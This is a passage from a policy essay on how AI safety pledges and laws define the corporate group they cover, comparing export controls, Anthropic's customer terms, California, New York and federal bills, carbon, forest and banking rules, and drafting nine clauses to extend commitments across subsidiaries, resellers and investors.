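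The rule is not in force. The government suspended it on 10 November 2025, after six weeks, as part of a trade truce with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. Because the rule was in force so briefly, there is almost no evidence of how exporters or listed companies would respond to it.

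Another export rule, in force since 19 November 2026, uses the location of a company's headquarters instead of an ownership percentage. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo, and companies whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there. This avoids the problem of the 49% stake in a long chain of subsidiaries, but a group might escape the rule by moving its headquarters.

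### Anthropic's rule for its customers

Anthropic voluntarily adopted a similar test a few weeks before the Affiliates Rule. Its terms already barred customers in certain places, including China, but *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) reported that companies from those places were still getting access, for example through subsidiaries incorporated in other countries. The new terms bar any organisation controlled from those places through its ownership, wherever it operates. This includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies in those places.

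The two thresholds differ for a joint venture owned half by a Chinese company and half by an American one. The Affiliates Rule would restrict the venture if the Chinese owner were listed, because 50% is enough. Anthropic's ownership threshold would not, although its broader wording about control might. Anthropic also interprets its own terms, so it can refuse a customer it has doubts about without proving who controls that customer.

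The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that two other developers, OpenAI and Google, had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as likely to have ties to China's armed forces, but that list restricts the Pentagon's own purchasing, and the sales were legal. The Affiliates Rule would not extend the list to subsidiaries even if it were in force. OpenAI has said it serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it can enforce its protections. Google permits its services in Singapore under policies that ban distillation (training a rival model on another model's answers).

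An ownership test also fails if customers lie about who they are. In June 2026, Anthropic told a Senate committee that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct nearly 29 million exchanges with its model Claude. If that is right, the accounts got through because Anthropic did not know who was behind them, and a lower ownership threshold would not have stopped them. The Atlantic Council recommends making resellers and large customers disclose their real owners. It also wants officials to track key people who leave a restricted company for a new one, as founders and staff in the spyware trade often do. Such a rule would cover people who move in a licence-and-hire deal, whom an ownership test misses.

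Anthropic defines its customers' corporate groups more carefully than its own. The passages of its safety framework that METR compared refer only to "we". The two tasks differ because Anthropic can enforce a rule about customers by refusing to sell to them. But the customer rule shows that an AI company can write a workable group definition into its own terms.

### State laws that count the group's revenue

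California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. It defines an affiliate broadly, as anyone "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, directly or through intermediaries, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal research site. But the law uses the term only to measure a developer's size. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

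Suppose L, the lab in the invented group, earns $100 million a year, and its parent P and the other companies P controls earn $2 billion. L's own revenue would be below the threshold, but the group's revenue puts L over it. A rich group therefore cannot avoid the heavier duties by keeping its lab in a small subsidiary.

The duties still fall on L alone, because L trained the model. The law defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. P might count as a developer if it ordered the training, but otherwise it doesn't need a framework. C, the cloud seller, doesn't need one to sell L's model either. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI laws, finds that California's and New York's laws put obligations only on developers. An earlier California bill, which the governor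 vetoed in 2024, would also have covered suppliers of computing power.

The definition also leaves a possible gap for a group that divides the training between companies. Suppose L uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model, and C then uses another 3 × 10²⁵ to improve it. The total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ makes it a frontier model. But a company counts as a frontier developer only if its own computing power crosses the same threshold, and neither company's does. On a literal reading, the model has no frontier developer. A court might well reject that reading, and there is no sign that any company has split its training to use this gap. Splitting also becomes impractical for larger models, because a group would need at least ten companies to divide 10²⁷ operations.

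#### New York

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It originally identified large developers by computing power, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that an amendment replaced that test with California's revenue threshold. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, also uses California's definition of an affiliate and leaves the duties with the developer.

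New York's definition of a "person", however, includes a "group of persons acting in concert". The state could argue that L and C acted in concert when they divided the training, and so were one developer. California's definitions don't include that phrase.

New York will also collect information about owners. A large developer must file a statement with a state office, listing every name under which it does business. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must also name everyone who has owned 5% or more of the developer at any time in the past five years. For a listed company, it only has to name owners of 50% or more. The developer must file again every two years, or sooner if a frontier model changes owners or the other details change materially.

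AI research lacks a record that follows a model from one company to the next, and these filings could provide part of it. They would show the sale of a model to a sister company, but probably not a licence to use it, because a licence does not change who owns the model. A company would also not have to file again if a whole team left, unless the departure changed something in the statement.

#### The federal bills

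Representative Jay Obernolte and several colleagues from both parties introduced the federal FRONTIER Act bill on 23 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts affiliates towards two thresholds, both measured over three years. A large developer has revenue above $50 million and spends at least $1 billion on AI development. A very large one has revenue above $5 billion and spends at least $10 billion. Counting spending as well as revenue would cover a well-funded lab that has not yet sold much.

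Like the state laws, the bill puts the duty to have a framework on the developer. Its definition of an affiliate covers a company that controls another "through an intermediary", which, read literally, leaves out a parent that owns its subsidiary directly. Suppose P owns L directly, L spends $900 million on AI development, and P spends another $200 million. Their combined spending passes the $1 billion threshold, but if P is not an affiliate, its spending doesn't count and L stays below it. This looks like a drafting error, since California's version covers both direct and indirect control, and Congress could fix it by adding a few words.

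The bill is not law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the eleven AI bills that had cleared committee by mid-September had reached the House floor. A separate draft from June, the Great American AI Act, would limit state laws on AI for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. If Congress passed such a limit, the definitions in California and New York law might matter much less.

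### Regulating companies instead of models

Coverage under all these laws depends on whether someone trained a model with a large amount of computing power. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that it should depend on the characteristics of the company instead. Under their proposal, if a company met a condition such as spending more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research, the rules would cover its risky activities as a whole.

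They argue, in part, that the computing power used in training is a poor guide to danger. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, was better at mathematics and coding than many larger models, but almost certainly fell below the 10²⁶ threshold. A law could instead name the dangerous abilities, but then a company would have a reason not to look for them. Spending is easier to measure, and the list of companies that spend the most changes more slowly than the technology.

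Some dangers do not come from any one model. A company might guard a valuable algorithm badly or fail to vet its staff. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a developer with a highly capable agent without secret information about biological weapons and a much weaker model trained on such information. Together, the two could be dangerous even if each passed its tests. In a corporate group, they could belong to different subsidiaries with separate safety frameworks, and there might be no one responsible for testing them together.

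A rule for companies would also prevent some arguments about wording. The White House testing promise covers "new models", so a signatory can dispute whether an improved version is new. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a company could instead report at regular intervals on dangerous abilities it has found in anything it is training, storing or using.

They consider the objection that a company could divide its spending among several legal entities. Three subsidiaries could each spend $400 million, for a total of $1.2 billion, and each stay under the limit. Their sample clause, which refers to "an individual or entity", would arguably miss all three. They reply that American law already has ways to deal with this. Courts can disregard the separation between companies, labour law can treat linked employers as one, and banking law has tests for common control. They add that so few companies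 work at the frontier that it would be obvious if one tried to split itself up.

These doctrines work well against a crude split, though adding affiliates to the spending threshold, as the FRONTIER Act does, would be simpler than relying on a court. They work less well for partners. Microsoft and OpenAI are not under common control, and neither were Google and Character.AI, so none of the doctrines would easily have treated either pair as one entity.

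A more serious objection, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, is that a rule for the biggest spenders will miss many of the companies that matter if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. They still think the rule would be needed for the leading developers, but they write that "we do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate everyone else.

In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, give another reason to look beyond the company that trained the model. A model can become more capable after its developer has tested it, because a user can give it more computing time for each answer, build better software around it, or connect it to restricted data such as classified research. C could do any of these with L's model, and so could an army, but a duty on the whole group would cover only C's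 improvements. The researchers want rules for companies and cloud services in addition to model testing.

### Equity share and control in carbon accounts

Companies that report greenhouse gas emissions have had to settle the same question for joint ventures and part-owned firms. Most follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a standard written by the World Resources Institute and a business association. It lets a company count emissions in proportion to its ownership (the equity share approach) or count everything from the operations it controls and nothing from the rest (the control approach). Control usually means operational control, which is full authority to set an operation's working policies.

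The table shows how much the choice can matter for a company with stakes in three businesses. Emissions are in thousands of tonnes a year.

| Business | Emissions | Stake | Who runs it | Counted by equity share | Counted by operational control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary | 50 | 80% | The company | 40 | 50 |
| Joint venture | 100 | 50% | Its partner | 50 | 0 |
| Part-owned firm | 200 | 20% | Its own managers | 40 | 0 |
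| **Total** | **350** | | | **130** | **50** |

The standard accepts both the equity-share total, which reflects what the company stands to gain, and the operational-control total, which reflects what it can change. But a company that wanted a low figure would choose operational control here, and could lower the figure further by letting a partner run the subsidiary. The standard limits this by requiring the same approach throughout the company, and it encourages companies to report both totals. Emissions from excluded investments should also appear in a separate category for indirect emissions, but companies often estimate that category roughly and outsiders pay less attention to it.

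If every owner reported by equity share, the shares would add up to the full 350. Reporting by operational control would also total 350, provided the operator of each business reported. If the partner that runs the joint venture publishes nothing, the venture's 100 is missing from the public accounts. A group of AI companies would have the same problem if one made no promise and the others promised to test only the models they controlled.

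Equity share works poorly for safety testing because a company that owns 20% of a firm cannot usefully run 20% of a test for biological weapons risk, the way it can count 20% of the firm's emissions. Proportional shares make more sense for money, such as what each owner pays toward an outside evaluation.

The Science Based Targets initiative builds on these accounts. Its criteria require a parent's target to include the emissions of every subsidiary within the boundary the parent has chosen, whether that boundary is based on equity share or control. This applies even to subsidiaries with their own targets, so a parent cannot exclude a high-emitting subsidiary by giving it a separate, easier target. The initiative recommends but does not require that only parents submit targets. A low-emitting subsidiary can therefore win approval for its target while its parent has none, much as one lab can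 sign a safety pledge for itself.

### Forest rules that look behind the shares

A test based on shareholdings misses companies that a group controls without officially owning any of their shares. The shadow companies that cleared forest in Indonesia would have passed the Affiliates Rule's test because employees or relatives held the shares. The Accountability Framework, which a coalition of environmental and human rights organisations launched in 2019 to guide companies' promises about forests, covers such cases. Its definition of a corporate group includes all the legal entities linked by a relationship in which one controls the actions or performance of another.

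The framework then lists signs of such a relationship. Formal ownership is one, but the others include:

- members of the same family owning or running the companies
- the same people serving as officials of several companies
- contracts or loans that let one company direct another
- nominees or offshore companies hiding the real owner
- a shared address, land or office services.

None of these signs proves control. Relatives may be genuine competitors, and thousands of unrelated companies can share a law firm's address. The signs are most useful together. A plantation company that has a group's employees as directors, uses the group's offices and sells it everything it grows probably belongs to the group, whoever holds the shares.

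The Forest Stewardship Council's Policy for Association bars companies from certification if they are involved in destructive practices such as illegal logging, even in forests they haven't submitted for certification. This stops a company from selling certified wood from one forest while a sister company destroys another. The 2011 version covered related companies only if they were linked by at least 51% of ownership or voting power. The version in force since January 2023 covers the whole corporate group, which it defines by control.

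The council can enforce this because companies want its label. If it ends its association with a group, well-managed subsidiaries lose their certificates along with the offender. This seems unfair to those subsidiaries, but it gives the parent company a strong reason to look for problems throughout the group. Companies that sign voluntary AI pledges have no comparable label to lose.

A control test also takes far more work than checking an ownership percentage. Someone has to collect company records, interview people and weigh the evidence of control, and a group that wants to hide its links will not cooperate. A broader definition would have made it easier to challenge Asia Pulp & Paper's claims about its suppliers, but only because journalists had already searched the records.

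### Banks after Banco Ambrosiano

Bank supervisors went furthest because they wanted to know the condition of the whole group, not only which companies were in it. Banco Ambrosiano, then Italy's largest private bank, collapsed in 1982. It had a holding company in Luxembourg, and its subsidiaries in places such as the Bahamas and Peru had lent more than a billion dollars, much of it to shell companies linked to the bank's chairman, Roberto Calvi. Italian officials could see little of this. Luxembourg did not supervise the holding company as a bank because Luxembourg law did not class it as one. The Italian authorities rescued the bank in Milan but refused to cover the Luxembourg company's debts.

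The following year, the Basel Committee, a forum of banking supervisors, revised its agreement on how countries should divide the work. The Committee adopted the principle of consolidated supervision, under which the authority in a bank's home country examines the risks of the bank's worldwide business as a whole. Local supervisors still oversee the subsidiaries in their own countries.

Consolidation can reveal weaknesses that separate inspections miss. Suppose a bank has $100 million of its shareholders' money to absorb losses and puts $40 million of it into a subsidiary. Separate accounts show $100 million at the bank and $40 million at the subsidiary, which adds up to $140 million because the $40 million is counted twice. Consolidated accounts count it once and show the true total of $100 million.

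Another bank, the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), soon got around the new arrangement. Its holding company was in Luxembourg, its two main banking subsidiaries were in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, and much of its management was in London. No supervisor was effectively responsible for the whole group, and the bank hid enormous losses until regulators closed it in 1991. In 1992 the Basel Committee responded with minimum standards under which a country could restrict or refuse a foreign bank if no capable home authority supervised its entire group.

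The banking rules work because supervisors can demand records from every part of a group and withdraw a licence if they do not get them. An AI company that signs a voluntary pledge gives nobody those powers. It could still make one body responsible for risks across the group, as the banking rules do, including risks that arise between subsidiaries. The nearest example so far is the safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit, whose authority extends to its controlled affiliates.

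### A 20% stake under each test

The last column of the table shows whether each test would treat S, the start-up in which P's venture fund holds 20%, as part of P's group, or what it would count instead.

| Rule | Test | Conduct that prompted it | A way round it | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliates Rule (suspended) | 50% or more, added together | Buying through new, unlisted companies | Hold 49% | No, but a red flag |
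| Anthropic's customer terms | Control, including any stake above 50% | Access through foreign subsidiaries | Use false accounts | No |
| California and New York laws | Control, for revenue only | No known case | Stay below the group revenue threshold | No |
| Greenhouse Gas Protocol, equity share | Percentage owned | None; joint ventures needed a rule | Choose the control approach | 20% of its emissions |
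| Greenhouse Gas Protocol, operational control | Authority over working policies | None; joint ventures needed a rule | Let a partner run the business | No |
| Accountability Framework | Control, judged by many signs | Hidden ownership of plantations | Conceal the links | Only if other signs point to control |
| Forest Stewardship Council | Control (51% until 2023) | Destruction by related companies | Conceal the links | Only if P really controls it |
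| Consolidated bank supervision | The banking group as a whole | Risks hidden in foreign subsidiaries | Leave no single supervisor in charge | Usually only as an investment |

Most of the tests reasonably leave S out, because P cannot tell S what to do. P's fund could gain that power without buying another share, for example through a contract that let it choose S's managers. The control tests would then include S, but a count of shares would still show 20%.

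R is outside the group under all of these tests because it only licenses L's model. Even under the widest definition, L's promise would not cover R's use of the model.

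## How to write an AI commitment that covers the group

A commitment has to state both its safety duties, such as testing a frontier model before release, and the companies, models and activities they apply to. CSIS found that the main frontier AI frameworks converge on assessing risks, reducing them and disclosing how, but differ in what they govern. The nine clauses below therefore deal only with scope, and a drafter could add them to almost any existing pledge.

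Parts of the draft come from published proposals. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested regulating "closely related groups of entities" (clauses 1, 2 and 7). Wang and colleagues wanted duties that fit each company's role and that the public can verify (clauses 3, 8 and 9). The Atlantic Council recommended treating subsidiaries, resellers and investors as a single unit (clauses 4, 5 and 8). Only Wang and colleagues were writing about voluntary commitments. The sample wording and its numbers are new, as are the sliding scale for investors and the rule on licence-and-hire deals. No company has adopted any of it.

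The clauses refer to the invented group from earlier. The parent P controls the lab L, the cloud provider C and the venture fund V. V holds 20% of the start-up S, and the outside company R licenses L's model.

### Who makes the promise

> **Clause 1.** P makes this commitment for itself and for every company it controls, now or later, in any country. P will make sure that each of them keeps it.

Without this clause, a promise by L does not bind C, and a promise by P may bind only P. The law does not fill this gap, because corporate law has no statutory scheme recognising the links between the companies in a group (Chatman, *Corporate Family Matters*, 2021). P should also sign under its full legal name, because news reports can be unclear about who signed. For example, CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) describes the companies' leaders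 as the signatories of the September accord.

The words "in any country" are there because companies set up subsidiaries abroad to escape rules at home. The Atlantic Council mapped the spyware market from 1992 to 2024 and found that vendors did this systematically. QuaDream, an Israeli vendor facing export controls, used a subsidiary outside Israel to reach European customers.

P may need time to bring a newly bought company up to standard. A fair commitment would apply to that company's new models at once and allow 90 days for testing the models already in use.

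The clause does not work when the companies have no common parent to sign it, as with xAI and X in 2024. In that case, either the person who controls them or each company has to sign.

> **Clause 2.** P controls a company if it holds at least half the votes, or if it can direct the company's management or policies by contract, through the right to choose directors, or in practice.

This definition adapts one in a California clean-up statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Health and Safety Code section 79875*. The statute's test is whether one entity can direct another's management and policies, or owns more than 50% of its voting power. Changing "more than 50%" to "at least half" also covers a joint venture with two equal owners. Neither owner can order such a venture to run a test, but each can usually block a release that the other wants.

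People will argue about what "in practice" means. *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure* (Vaithyanathan, 2026) counts eight deals between AI labs and large technology companies that competition authorities in four jurisdictions have reviewed since late 2023. The authorities found that nearly all fell outside merger law. Britain's CMA conceded that there is no "bright line" between material influence and de facto control. In October 2025, Microsoft disclosed a stake of about 27% in OpenAI. Even combined with its rights to OpenAI's technology, that stake fell short of control.

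It seems better to limit clause 2 to companies that P can instruct, and to deal with the others in clause 5. A threshold low enough to cover Microsoft would also cover ordinary investments. Vaithyanathan makes the same point about merger law.

### Which activities the promise covers

> **Clause 3.** The duties apply to every company in the group that trains, changes, hosts, sells or builds on a frontier model, whoever developed it. Each company carries out the duties for its role.

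New York's new AI law leaves out companies that only use, license, host or build on other developers' models, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A commitment that covers the group is meant to close this gap.

Giving every company the same duties would not work either. Wang and colleagues prefer the approach of the White House's 2024 commitments on sexual abuse images, which gave Meta and Microsoft different obligations because they run different platforms. A promise to test models could be divided like this:

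| Role | Duty |
|---|---|
| Trains a model | Test it before anyone uses it, including the group's own staff |
| Changes a model | Test it again if the change could add a dangerous ability |
| Hosts or sells a model | Confirm that the developer has tested it, or test it before listing it |
| Builds a model into a product | Keep the developer's safeguards in place and report serious misuse |

The first row covers internal use, which the 2023 White House testing promise left out. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) likewise argues that rules for AI companies could cover all of a company's models, including those it doesn't release.

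The pledge also needs a definition of a frontier model that does not depend on who made it. If the definition compared each new model with the group's own best, it would not cover C's weaker model. The definition should also count all of a model's training, whichever company did it, so that L and C could not stay under a threshold by dividing the work. New York and California already count later fine-tuning towards a model's total, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), although their definitions of a developer still allow companies to divide the work.

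That leaves the question of when an altered model becomes a new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan avoid this question when they discuss model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave. They would let a developer decide what counts as a separate model, as long as an up-to-date public specification covers each one. P could treat test reports the same way, so that every model in use has a current report, whatever its name or version number.

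> **Clause 4.** The group will supply frontier models to outside companies only under contracts that pass its usage policy on to every later customer, let an independent auditor check this, and require the reseller to suspend any customer who seriously breaks the policy. If the reseller refuses, the group will suspend the reseller.

OpenAI's public ban on military use did not clearly apply to customers who used its models through Microsoft's cloud. A flow-down clause, which requires a reseller to put the same restrictions in its customers' contracts, would have settled whether it did. An auditor would check contracts and settings rather than prompts, so customers' prompts would stay confidential. If a customer broke the ban, suspending that customer before acting against the reseller would avoid disrupting the reseller's other customers.

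The clause is weakest on classified networks, which an ordinary auditor cannot access. P could ask the customer to allow an auditor with a security clearance. If the customer refused, P would have to turn down the sale or declare an exception under clause 8.

> **Clause 5.** Before investing in a company that trains frontier models, the group will check that the company has a safety framework. If the group will hold 10% of the shares, a board seat or rights to the company's technology, it will also make outside testing a condition of the investment. If the company breaks that condition and does not fix the breach within six months, the group will stop funding it and sell the stake.

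The duties increase with influence because V can choose its investments freely but cannot give S orders. The 10% figure is arbitrary. Rights to technology appear alongside it because, as Vaithyanathan observes, a small stake can give an investor much of the influence that buying the company would.

Limiting the clause to companies that train frontier models keeps the work manageable for a fund with hundreds of investments. If P had promised to stay out of weapons work instead, V would check start-ups for weapons work. Either way, V should also review the stakes it already holds when P signs. Google never said that its fund Gradient had done this in 2018. Selling a stake is the last resort because V loses its rights when it gives up its shares. If V does sell, it could at least look for a buyer who would accept the same condition.

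### Reorganisations and workarounds

> **Clause 6.** P will not merge, or sell a frontier model or the business that makes it, unless the new owner adopts this commitment. A change of name does not affect this commitment. If the group hires most of another company's technical team and licenses its technology, it will adopt that company's published safety promises for the work, or announce which ones it is dropping.

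A public promise by P does not bind a buyer, so P has to write the promise into the contract of sale. P can do this before the deal closes but has very little power to do so afterwards.

The last sentence of the clause covers deals according to what they achieve, whatever their legal form. This approach has some precedent in Brazil, where the competition authority ordered a review of Microsoft's deal with Inflection because it considered the deal equivalent in substance to a conventional acquisition, even though it fell below the usual revenue thresholds. But the same authority found that Google's deal with Character.AI fell outside merger law, so a test of substance can give uneven results. A numerical trigger, such as the transfer of more than half of the technical staff within a year, would be more predictable.

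The clause does not apply to engineers who resign on their own initiative, because they should stay free to work anywhere. A buyer could also avoid the clause by hiring a team without taking a licence, but it would then have no right to use the models the team had built.

> **Clause 7.** The group will not knowingly supply models, money or staff so that another company can do what this commitment forbids the group to do.

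This clause covers arrangements that the other clauses fail to foresee. Courts use a similar idea when they decide whether to treat sister companies as one business. Plaintiff Magazine's *Using the Single-Enterprise Doctrine to hold sister corporations liable* lists the signs they look for, including using a company as a shield to avoid performing a contract and forming one to take over somebody else's existing liability.

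The word "knowingly" is a compromise. If the clause required proof that P meant to evade its promise, it would hardly ever apply, because companies seldom write such intentions down. Without "knowingly", P would break its promise whenever a customer secretly misused a model.

### How outsiders can check

> **Clause 8.** P will publish a register of every company in the group that trains, changes, hosts, sells or builds on frontier models, and of every developer of such models in which the group holds a stake. The register will list anything that P excludes from this commitment, with the reason. This commitment covers everything in the group that the register does not list as excluded.

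The last sentence is the most important because it makes the pledge in clause 8 cover any subsidiary that isn't mentioned. The existing pledges leave the position of those subsidiaries unclear.

New York's financial regulator will soon publish a list of the large developers that have filed ownership statements, and it can fine a company $1,000 a day for not filing one, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. This will be only a partial register, because it will not show which of the developers' affiliates host or resell models. California requires no ownership statement.

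Some entries may be sensitive. New York's law lets a developer redact its published safety documents to protect trade secrets or national security, but the developer must say what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. P could follow the same rule and write, for example, "one company, excluded because its customer is classified".

Wang and colleagues praise a page on Anthropic's website that lists each of its voluntary commitments beside the steps it has taken. This page could grow into a register, with another column naming the company responsible for each step.

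> **Clause 9.** An outside auditor will check the register every year and publish its findings. P will give 90 days' public notice, with reasons, before it adds an exclusion or withdraws any part of this commitment.

Companies are not reliable judges of their own compliance. Meta said that publishing material about its models fulfilled its White House promise to share information with governments and other companies. Wang and colleagues gave it no credit because the material was already public. An auditor could compare the register with the group's chip purchases and cloud bills. A subsidiary that used a vast amount of computing power but was missing from the register would stand out.

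The notice period goes further than New York's law, which gives a large developer 30 days after a material change to its safety framework to publish the new version and a justification. Advance notice would let staff, customers and governments object while P could still drop the change.

### The invented group under the draft

Suppose P adopts all nine clauses, promises to test frontier models, and forbids weapons design in its usage policy. V already owns its 20% of S.

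| Company | What it must do | Clauses | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **P** | Publish the register and answer for L, C and V | 1, 8, 9 | It can withdraw after 90 days |
| **L** | Test its models and put the usage policy into R's licence | 3, 4 | Its tests may be poor |
| **C** | Test its own model, and check outside models before selling them | 3, 4 | Outside developers may not share their results |
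| **V** | Review its stake in S, and ask for outside testing before investing more | 5 | S may not need more of V's money |
| **S** | Nothing, unless it accepts V's condition | 5 | It has made no promise to the public |
| **R** | Follow the usage policy and pass it on | 4 | A customer may hide what it is doing |

Now an arms maker wants help designing a weapon. L refuses. The arms maker then asks C, which must also refuse, although the existing pledges might have let it accept. R's licence also forbids the work. Some of P's managers then offer to buy L's model and set up a separate company to serve the arms maker. Clause 6 prevents the sale unless the new company adopts the commitment, and clause 7 prevents P from lending it engineers for the job.

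The draft stops the group from moving the work across its own boundary, but the arms maker can still take the work to S or to a developer that has promised nothing. As with the factories that changed hands, the total amount of harmful activity might stay the same.

### The clauses and the real cases

The next table assumes that each company's promises had included the nine clauses from the beginning.

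| Case | Clauses that might have helped | What they would not have changed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's models and armed forces | 8, by making the 2014 condition public | Google's freedom to drop its weapons ban in 2025 |
| xAI's merger with SpaceX | 6, by making SpaceX adopt the Seoul commitments | Grok's sexualised images, which those commitments did not address |
| Rekognition and Ring | 8, by showing whether the police pause covered Ring | Police requests for Ring video |
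| OpenAI's models on Azure | 4, by extending the military ban to Microsoft's customers | Microsoft's bargaining power |
| Claude and the Pentagon | Few, since Anthropic's partners had accepted its limits | The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" |
| Google and Character.AI | 5, by attaching conditions to Google's investment | The founders' freedom to leave |
| Inflection and Microsoft | 6, by carrying over Inflection's safety policy | Probably little, as both had signed the same joint pledges |
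| The GPT-4 test in India | 3, by requiring review before any use | Microsoft's failure to follow an existing rule |
| Microsoft and AnyVision | 5, if Microsoft had screened for surveillance work | The auditors' lack of access to secret records |
| Gradient's drone start-ups | 5, by requiring a review of old investments | The argument over what counts as weapons work |

What companies disclosed would have changed in more of these cases than what they did. Google, for example, agreed to the 2014 condition itself as the buyer, so the condition already had the parent's signature. If the text had been public, DeepMind's staff would have known whether it covered Google's cloud business. But when Google withdrew its weapons ban in February 2025, clause 9 would have given the staff only 90 extra days, and the Pentagon agreement on classified use came more than a year later.

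In 2023, OpenAI would have had to choose between writing its military ban into Microsoft's licence and publishing an exclusion admitting that the ban did not apply on Azure. The exclusion seems more likely, because Microsoft was its largest investor and might have refused the ban. Readers of OpenAI's policy would at least have known what the ban covered.

The draft might have made matters worse for Anthropic. A duty to suspend a customer is hard to carry out when the developer cannot see what the customer does. Pressing for audit rights on a classified network would probably have started the quarrel with the Pentagon sooner.

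In the Character.AI case, the draft would have applied only if Google had publicly committed to the internal policies under which it held back its engineers' chatbot. Clause 5, reworded to cover chatbots, might then have led Google to insist that Character.AI follow Google's release rules when Google invested in 2023. But the start-up had other investors and might have bought its computing power from another company.

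None of the clauses would have done much to prevent the test in India, because Microsoft did not follow its existing review procedure. Clause 3 would only have ruled out the excuse that a small trial is not a major release.

### Objections

Fewer companies would probably sign a group-wide pledge, which may worry governments, but the number of signatures is a poor measure of coverage. Suppose ten groups each contain five companies that work with frontier models. If one company from each group signs a pledge that binds only the signatory, the pledge covers ten companies. A group-wide pledge would cover twenty even if only four groups signed. The narrow pledge could still be better if the six groups that refused the group-wide one were the most dangerous.

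A government could also offer something in return, as two attorneys general did when OpenAI wanted their consent to its restructuring. Under Ball's proposal, a developer could choose to submit to a government-authorised private oversight body. If it met the body's standards, it would be protected from lawsuits over harm done by customers who misused its models. A government could make group-wide coverage a condition of that protection. However, victims of misuse would lose a possible claim against the developer.

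A small licensee probably won't refuse the terms in clause 4, but an army or a large cloud company can. The commitment could then allow P to make the sale anyway and list it as an exclusion. This would weaken the clause considerably, and if P excluded its biggest customer, it would have promised very little. P would also have to announce the exclusion, which OpenAI never had to do about Azure.

The draft increases P's legal risk. English courts have said that a parent may owe a duty of care if it publicly claims to supervise its subsidiaries, and clause 1 is such a claim. P could reduce the risk by promising specific actions and then doing them. For example, it could promise that it "will require each company to test its models and will check the results every year". Honest mistakes in the register are a smaller worry. According to Davis Polk, New York's law, for example, does not penalise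 a wrong statement about a safety framework if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

If L licensed its model to R last year without a flow-down clause, L cannot add one unless R agrees. The commitment can cover new contracts and renewals, and list old contracts as exclusions until they expire. Each exclusion needs an end date, or a group could keep renewing an old licence on its original terms.

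The hardest objection to answer is that P can withdraw the whole commitment. Ninety days' notice makes withdrawal more embarrassing but does not prevent it. P could strengthen the promise by making it to someone who can enforce it, such as a state attorney general or a large customer.

The US government is considering a more drastic solution, a self-regulatory organisation for AI. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes a version whose rules would legally bind all frontier developers. The organisation would enforce its rules directly, and companies could appeal to the supervising agency and then to a federal court. This would stop P from withdrawing, but only by making the commitment mandatory. Critics fear that the industry would capture the organisation or that its rules would stifle development. The rules would also need something like clauses 1 to 3, since a rule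 that binds "developers" leaves open whether it binds C.

### A minimal version

A company that finds nine clauses too many could start with clauses 1, 3 and 8. P needs nobody else's consent for these three, and the whole text is short:

> P makes this commitment for itself and every company it controls, now or later. It applies to any of them that trains, changes, hosts, sells or builds on a frontier model. P will publish a list of these companies and of anything it excludes, with the reason for each exclusion. This commitment covers whatever the list does not exclude.

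Writing a commitment to cover the whole group would settle whether a promise by Google covers Google DeepMind, Google Cloud and Waymo, and whether one by Amazon covers Ring. This would take little extra work, because a parent company already has to identify the companies it controls to prepare its accounts.

The commitment leaves several gaps. It doesn't define "controls", so P could read the word narrowly, although the list would show that P had done so. R could use L's model under looser rules, and V could fund a start-up that tests nothing. A merger might end the commitment, and P could withdraw it without notice.

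Nobody would check the list either, but the six companies that signed the White House accord in September could easily fix that. They are already due to hire outside auditors and could ask them to check the list too.
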